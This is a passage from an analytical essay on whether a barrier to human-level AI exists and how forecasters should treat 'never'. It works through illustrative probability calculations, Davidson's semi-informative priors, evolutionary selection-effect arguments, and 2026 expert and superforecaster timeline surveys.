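Some researchers think there is no longer any failure to explain. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They think it is too strict to require perfection, mastery of every subject, or a mind that works like a human one, because no person meets the first two requirements and an intelligent alien might not meet the third.

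Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but the model did this well only when instructed to play a certain kind of character, and the conversations were short. Chen and colleagues rely more on the range of what the models can do, from solving difficult mathematics problems to writing code and conversing in many languages. They argue that we judge other people to be intelligent on similar evidence. They answer the objection that the models have no bodies by arguing that a lack of physical abilities doesn't make a person less intelligent.

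Others measure the same systems and reach a different conclusion. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence by the abilities of a well-educated adult, a definition that Goldfeder and colleagues later criticised. They divided human cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, vision and memory, and weighted them equally. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. That model was more than a year old by October 2026, but its result shows that a machine can do very well on most examinations and still lack an ability that every healthy adult has.

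After GPT-6 Astra came out, Marcus denied that it was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*. The ARC Prize Foundation said it wasn't claiming that the model was AGI either, despite the model's scores on the foundation's test.

Much of the disagreement is about what a machine has to match. Chen and colleagues count a machine as intelligent if it has enough breadth and depth, even if it has gaps. Human-level AI is a stricter standard, so the gaps matter more, and the machines of October 2026 probably fall short. The rejected research papers are weak evidence for this, because most people couldn't write an acceptable NeurIPS paper. Unfinished computer tasks and poor long-term memory are stronger evidence, because they concern things ordinary workers do every day.

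### Which claims the results refute

A claim that no program can do a particular task fails as soon as one program does it. The results of 2026 therefore refute what Bar-Hillel wrote about imaginable programs and what Dreyfus wrote about language and digital computers. They also count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on continually renewed tests, since the games in ARC-AGI-3 were new to the models. That prediction also covers every future test, so one test can't settle it.

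Faults in benchmarks such as SWE-bench can't rescue a claim of this kind unless they account for every apparent success.

High benchmark scores can't refute a correct theorem. Single-layer perceptrons with narrow tests still can't recognise connected figures, and no program solves the halting problem. Scores can't refute the Ingenia theorem's claim about situations of unlimited length either, but a gap in its proof puts the claim in doubt. Scores also can't answer Searle, because his argument isn't about behaviour, and they can't answer Penrose if he insists that a machine can prove a theorem without seeing that it is true.

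Claims about the whole range of human abilities are harder to test. A machine that solves research problems in mathematics but fails at a long office task refutes neither the view that human-level AI is close nor the view that machines will always lack some human ability. To make the second view testable, its defenders would have to name the missing ability in advance and describe a task that requires it, as Bar-Hillel did in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen."

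## What the absence of a known barrier implies for forecasts

Nobody has proved that a barrier to human-level AI exists, and no test score can show that there isn't one. A forecaster still has to give some probability that one exists. Suppose the forecaster starts at 20%. This figure and the other inputs in the next few calculations are only illustrative, but they help show how much different kinds of evidence should change that estimate.

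### What the lack of a proof is worth

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 possible worlds have a barrier, and that in each of those 200, mathematicians and physicists had only a 10% chance of proving it by now. They would have succeeded in 20 worlds and left the barrier unproved in 180. The other 800 worlds have no barrier, so nobody there has a valid proof of one. That makes 980 worlds without a proof, 180 of which have a barrier, so the lack of a proof lowers the probability of a barrier only from 20% to about 18%.

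Now suppose the researchers had an 80% chance of proving a barrier if one existed. Only 40 worlds would then have an unproved barrier, or about 5% of the 840 worlds without a proof.

The lack of a proof is evidence against a barrier only to the extent that people could have found one. They had a fair chance of finding a proof that rests on a short logical argument, since philosophers and logicians have examined Gödel's theorem for this purpose since at least 1961. Their chances were much worse for a barrier that concerns the amount of computation needed. Nobody has a mathematical definition of human behaviour to start from, and even P versus NP, which has an exact statement and has attracted far more effort, is still open. The lack of a proof is therefore better evidence against a simple logical barrier than against a computational one.

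### What a record of failure is worth

Seventy years of unsuccessful attempts, however, are evidence for a barrier. Suppose that without one, researchers have a 2% chance each year of building human-level AI. The chance that they fail 70 years in a row is 0.98⁷⁰, or about 24%. Human-level AI would then still be missing from about 194 of the 800 worlds without a barrier, and from all 200 worlds with one. The probability of a barrier rises from 20% to 200/394, or about 51%.

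This result depends heavily on the yearly chance.

| Yearly chance of success without a barrier | Chance of 70 failures in a row | Probability of a barrier after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 87% | 22% |
| 2% | 24% | 51% |
| 10% | 0.06% | more than 99% |

Failure is strong evidence of a barrier only for someone who had good reason to expect success. Chalmers, in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, wrote that many early predictions were not obviously unreasonable at the time, so their failure should make us reassess our beliefs. But a disappointed optimist could instead conclude that the problem is harder than it looked. Someone who started out thinking that a yearly chance of success of 2% was as likely as one of 0.2% would end up with a probability of about 31% for a barrier, and would think the lower yearly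 chance much more likely than the higher one.

The calculation also leaves out partial progress. Suppose human-level AI takes five steps in a fixed order, each with a 10% chance of success per year, and researchers completed the fourth step five years ago. If a barrier could only be at the last step, the time spent on the first four is not evidence for or against it. Only the last five years count as failures. Without a barrier, the chance of five failures in a row is about 59%, so the probability of a barrier rises from 20% to just 30%.

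If the barrier was equally likely to be at any of the five steps, progress is even stronger evidence against a barrier. In 160 of the 200 worlds with a barrier, it is at a step that researchers have already completed, so we can rule those worlds out. The other 40 are about 8% of the worlds that remain.

Recent results in mathematics and unfamiliar games make a barrier to human-level AI less likely if such AI needs those abilities and engineers can build on the same methods. Someone who considers the methods a dead end could accept all of these results without changing their estimate of that probability.

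### Possible does not mean soon

Even if we knew there was no barrier, we wouldn't know when to expect human-level AI. Controlled fusion is a useful comparison. Stars run on fusion, and a hydrogen bomb test in 1952 showed that people could produce it in large amounts on Earth. More than seventy years later, no fusion power station supplies electricity. In December 2022, physicists in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out of a fuel pellet by firing 2.05 megajoules of laser light at it, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

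The Sun proves that fusion is possible, but it also shows why a natural example can be a poor guide for engineers. Its core releases only about 280 watts per cubic metre, which is less heat per unit of volume than a human body produces. The Sun is bright because it is enormous, so a small copy would be useless as a power station. Engineers have to produce fusion under conditions much more extreme than those in the Sun.

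The roboticist Rodney Brooks used fusion to argue that human-level AI will take hundreds of years. In the passage that AI Impacts quotes, he also noted that Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916 and physicists first detected them in 2015. But Brooks chose slow examples. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and the first reactor was running by the end of 1942. Forecasts based on past projects need a less selective method.

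### Davidson's calculation

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to forecast AGI using very little information. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort researchers were putting into AI each year, and that they hadn't yet built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

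The simplest version treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2), as if we had also seen one success and one failure before we started. Davidson counted 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing in all 16 years up to 2036 was

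65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

or about 80%, because almost everything cancels. This gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious projects rarely succeed that quickly. He therefore replaced the 50% with a *first-trial probability* based on comparable projects. One comparison was with 11 major scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years. He considered all such evidence weak and favoured a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate.

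With that estimate, the chance of success after *n* failures is 1/(300 + *n*), or 1/364 after 64 failures. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/379, or about 96%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. Davidson calls the result a *semi-informative prior*, a starting probability that uses general knowledge about research projects but no details about AI.

In this calculation, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that the record is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Anyone who gives AGI by 2036 much less than a 5% chance must have expected from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. The record is also weak evidence for a barrier. If we use Davidson's central estimate instead of a fixed 2% a year, 70 straight failures have a probability of about 81% and raise the probability of a barrier only from 20%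 to about 24%.

Davidson also counted effort in researcher-years and in computing power. Both were growing fast, so more trials fit into the years before 2036, and his central estimates rose to 8% using researcher-years and 15% using computing power. For his overall forecast, he combined the three ways of counting and gave an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible. He estimated the chance of AGI at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

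A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, objects that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Davidson defends the trials as only a convenient way to spread probability over the years. He also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the yearly chances were within a factor of two of those in his own model.

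The more serious limitation, which Davidson chose deliberately, is that his forecaster never learns what existing AI systems can do. In 2021 he thought this omission made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the same omission could easily make them too low.

### What evolution shows about difficulty

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers may be able to as well, and Chalmers has given a version of this argument. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a problem with it. Intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or it might take so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Because of this *observation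 selection effect*, we could not have observed a failure.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or 1,000 if tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You find that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is heads?

According to the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone God created. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails. The probability of heads is therefore 100/101. According to the *Self-Indication Assumption*, your existence is evidence that there are many observers, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. Learning the number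 cancels this, so you should consider heads and tails equally likely.

These assumptions lead to very different conclusions about evolution. If we use the Self-Indication Assumption, we should be practically certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, because there would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us if it were easy. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh a factor that large. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will distrust such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The assumption would also make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as we gave this any chance to begin with.

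If we use only the Self-Sampling Assumption and compare ourselves with other intelligent observers, the fact that we evolved is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. But abilities that evolved more than once are evidence, because the selection effect guarantees only that each step on the way to humans happened at least once. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use, although their last common ancestor with people was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became clever largely independently of our ancestors. Getting from a primitive nervous system to that level therefore probably does not require extraordinary luck.

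This evidence is limited. The wormlike ancestor may already have had some rare feature that made all these brains possible. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once that we know of, although people may have prevented a second case by driving their closest relatives to extinction.

The timing of evolution is also informative. Shulman and Bostrom use an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Some locks take far longer than an hour on average, so most attempts fail. But in the rare successful attempts, each hard lock takes about a quarter of an hour, whether it normally takes ten hours or a million years. The time left over at the end is usually about the same length.

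In evolution, the locks correspond to improbable ("hard") steps and the hour to the period in which Earth can support life. Suppose that period lasts 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion of them remain, so that humans evolved after 80% of it had passed. If this took *n* hard steps, the chance of humans evolving so early, given that they evolved within the period at all, is about 0.8ⁿ. That is 21% for seven steps and about one in five billion for 100. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one of them has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. However, this reasoning limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty, and even a single step could be as improbable as opening the lock that takes a million years.

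Another version of the evolutionary argument is that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that Earth's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons at any time. A simple simulation needs about 1,000 operations a second for each neuron. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year would then take about 10³⁷ operations a second, and other assumptions about the neurons give figures from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest scientific supercomputer of 2025 could do fewer than 2 × 10¹⁸. Engineers could leave out much of what evolution did, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but nobody knows how much computation this would save.

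Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument without destroying it, which seems right. If human intelligence evolved only through extreme luck, forecasters would have reason to expect a long search for the design and so to use a lower yearly chance of success. That luck still would not be a barrier to strong AI, because brains exist and obey the laws of nature. It also matters less if engineers don't have to search blindly. Developers trained today's language models on human-written text, which gave the models some of the results of evolution without repeating it.

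### How current forecasts treat "never"

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026, of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records. The survey asked how likely it was that most members of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% in both groups. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

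The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, with running costs of no more than five times the cost of a person.

People often quote the year 2050 alone, but it leaves out the cases in which AGI doesn't arrive this century. If we combine the two medians, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This is a rough calculation, since the typical answers to two questions don't have to come from the same people.)

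The remaining 20% covers a barrier, but also a ban, a war, a very slow search, and a panel that can't agree on whether AGI has arrived. The panel would therefore have to put the chance of a barrier below 20%.

The experts may also be too cautious about the near future. They predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI systems would complete 80% of software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported 3.1 hours for one model at the same success rate. This is a small error on one kind of task and may have no bearing on the date of AGI.

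In an older survey, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. But respondents had to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science, and Grace and colleagues fitted each person's answers with a type of curve that always reaches 100% eventually, so the forecast gave no chance to "never". When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved to 2116, although the two achievements sound almost the same.

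Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect something called AGI much sooner. In late July 2026, the median forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, among about 1,900 forecasters. To qualify, a system has to pass a long conversation test and assemble a model car, among other things, but it doesn't have to match professionals in every occupation. Forecasters who think it will never happen can place their probability beyond the last date on the scale, but the median doesn't show how many do.

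Forecasts have also moved back and forth. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), which follows several individual forecasters, most changes in 2023 and 2024 were towards earlier dates and most in 2025 were towards later ones. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from a group that models the automation of programming, also reports slightly earlier dates.

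None of these changes followed the discovery or refutation of a barrier. They mostly reflect how forecasters interpret the latest systems. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes an important disagreement over whether success on tidy, well-defined tasks will carry over to messy ones, such as running a real shop. If it doesn't, the most likely result is a delay, since there would still be no general reason to think machines can't do messy work.

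### Whether the belief is a matter of faith

Selmer Bringsjord, the logician who later argued against Rapaport, thinks that such forecasts have no rational basis. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) discusses the belief that a "Singularity" will occur within about a century. The word usually refers to the moment when machines surpass human intelligence and begin to improve rapidly. The paper calls this event "weighty" and "unseen", like the events that religious people believe in, and distinguishes three approaches to such a belief. Rationalists want a deductive argument, empiricists want to perceive the event directly, and *fideists* believe without evidence or even against it.

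Bringsjord and Bringsjord argue that no deductive argument for the Singularity works. They also claim that the observable evidence counts against it, because a bright toddler handles language far better than any computer. They conclude that believers in the Singularity are fideists, and that scientists and engineers should not take the belief seriously.

The comparison with toddlers was fair in 2011, but computers now hold fluent conversations on most subjects. People remain much better at learning from little data, since a toddler learns to talk from tens of millions of words at most, while developers train language models on trillions. But anyone who took the comparison as evidence against the forecast should now count machine fluency as evidence for it.

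The three categories also leave out most of the reasoning behind ordinary forecasts. In 1939 nobody could deduce that an atomic bomb was coming, and nobody had seen one. Physicists who thought a bomb was likely had measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases and worked out what a chain reaction could do. They reasoned from evidence to a probable conclusion, which is neither proof nor faith. Forecasts of human-level AI use the same kind of reasoning, but with weaker evidence.

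If we needed a proof to believe that human-level AI will arrive, we would have no right to believe that it never will either. It is fair to accuse people of relying on faith only if they are certain about the outcome or would keep the same forecast whatever the evidence.

### An estimate under 1% that assumes no barrier

A forecaster can be very sceptical about the near future without believing in a barrier. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, agree that AGI is possible and even likely in the long run. They estimate the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. They list ten conditions and give each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

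| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Good robots become cheap and plentiful | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail the work | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
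| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply their probabilities for each step towards transformative AGI by 2043 and get 0.4%. Much of their scepticism concerns robots, factories and costs. They think it more likely than not that people will have the algorithms by then, and human-level AI would not need robots, because it only has to match people at cognitive tasks.

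In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one reader objected that we can multiply probabilities only if the events are independent, and that several of these events are clearly correlated. For example, if AGI cost little to run, people would have a much stronger reason to build chip factories. The reply was that the estimates already allow for this, and that the figure for chip production would otherwise be much lower than 46%. This reply is mathematically correct, because the chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given the first*, whether or not they are independent.

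Such estimates are hard to make well, though. The last few require imagining a world that already has cheap, fast-learning AGI and plenty of robots, and it is easy to keep thinking about the present world instead. Small errors in each estimate also compound, because the ten are multiplied together. They correspond to an average of about 58% per condition. If the right average were 80%, the product would be about 11%, and at 90% it would be about 35%.

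The lowest figure, 16% for running costs, depends on how much computing a brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a brain. Raising the 16% to 80% and keeping their other probabilities would bring their overall estimate to 2%. Transformative AGI by 2043 would still be unlikely, but its probability would no longer be below 1%, as their title claims.
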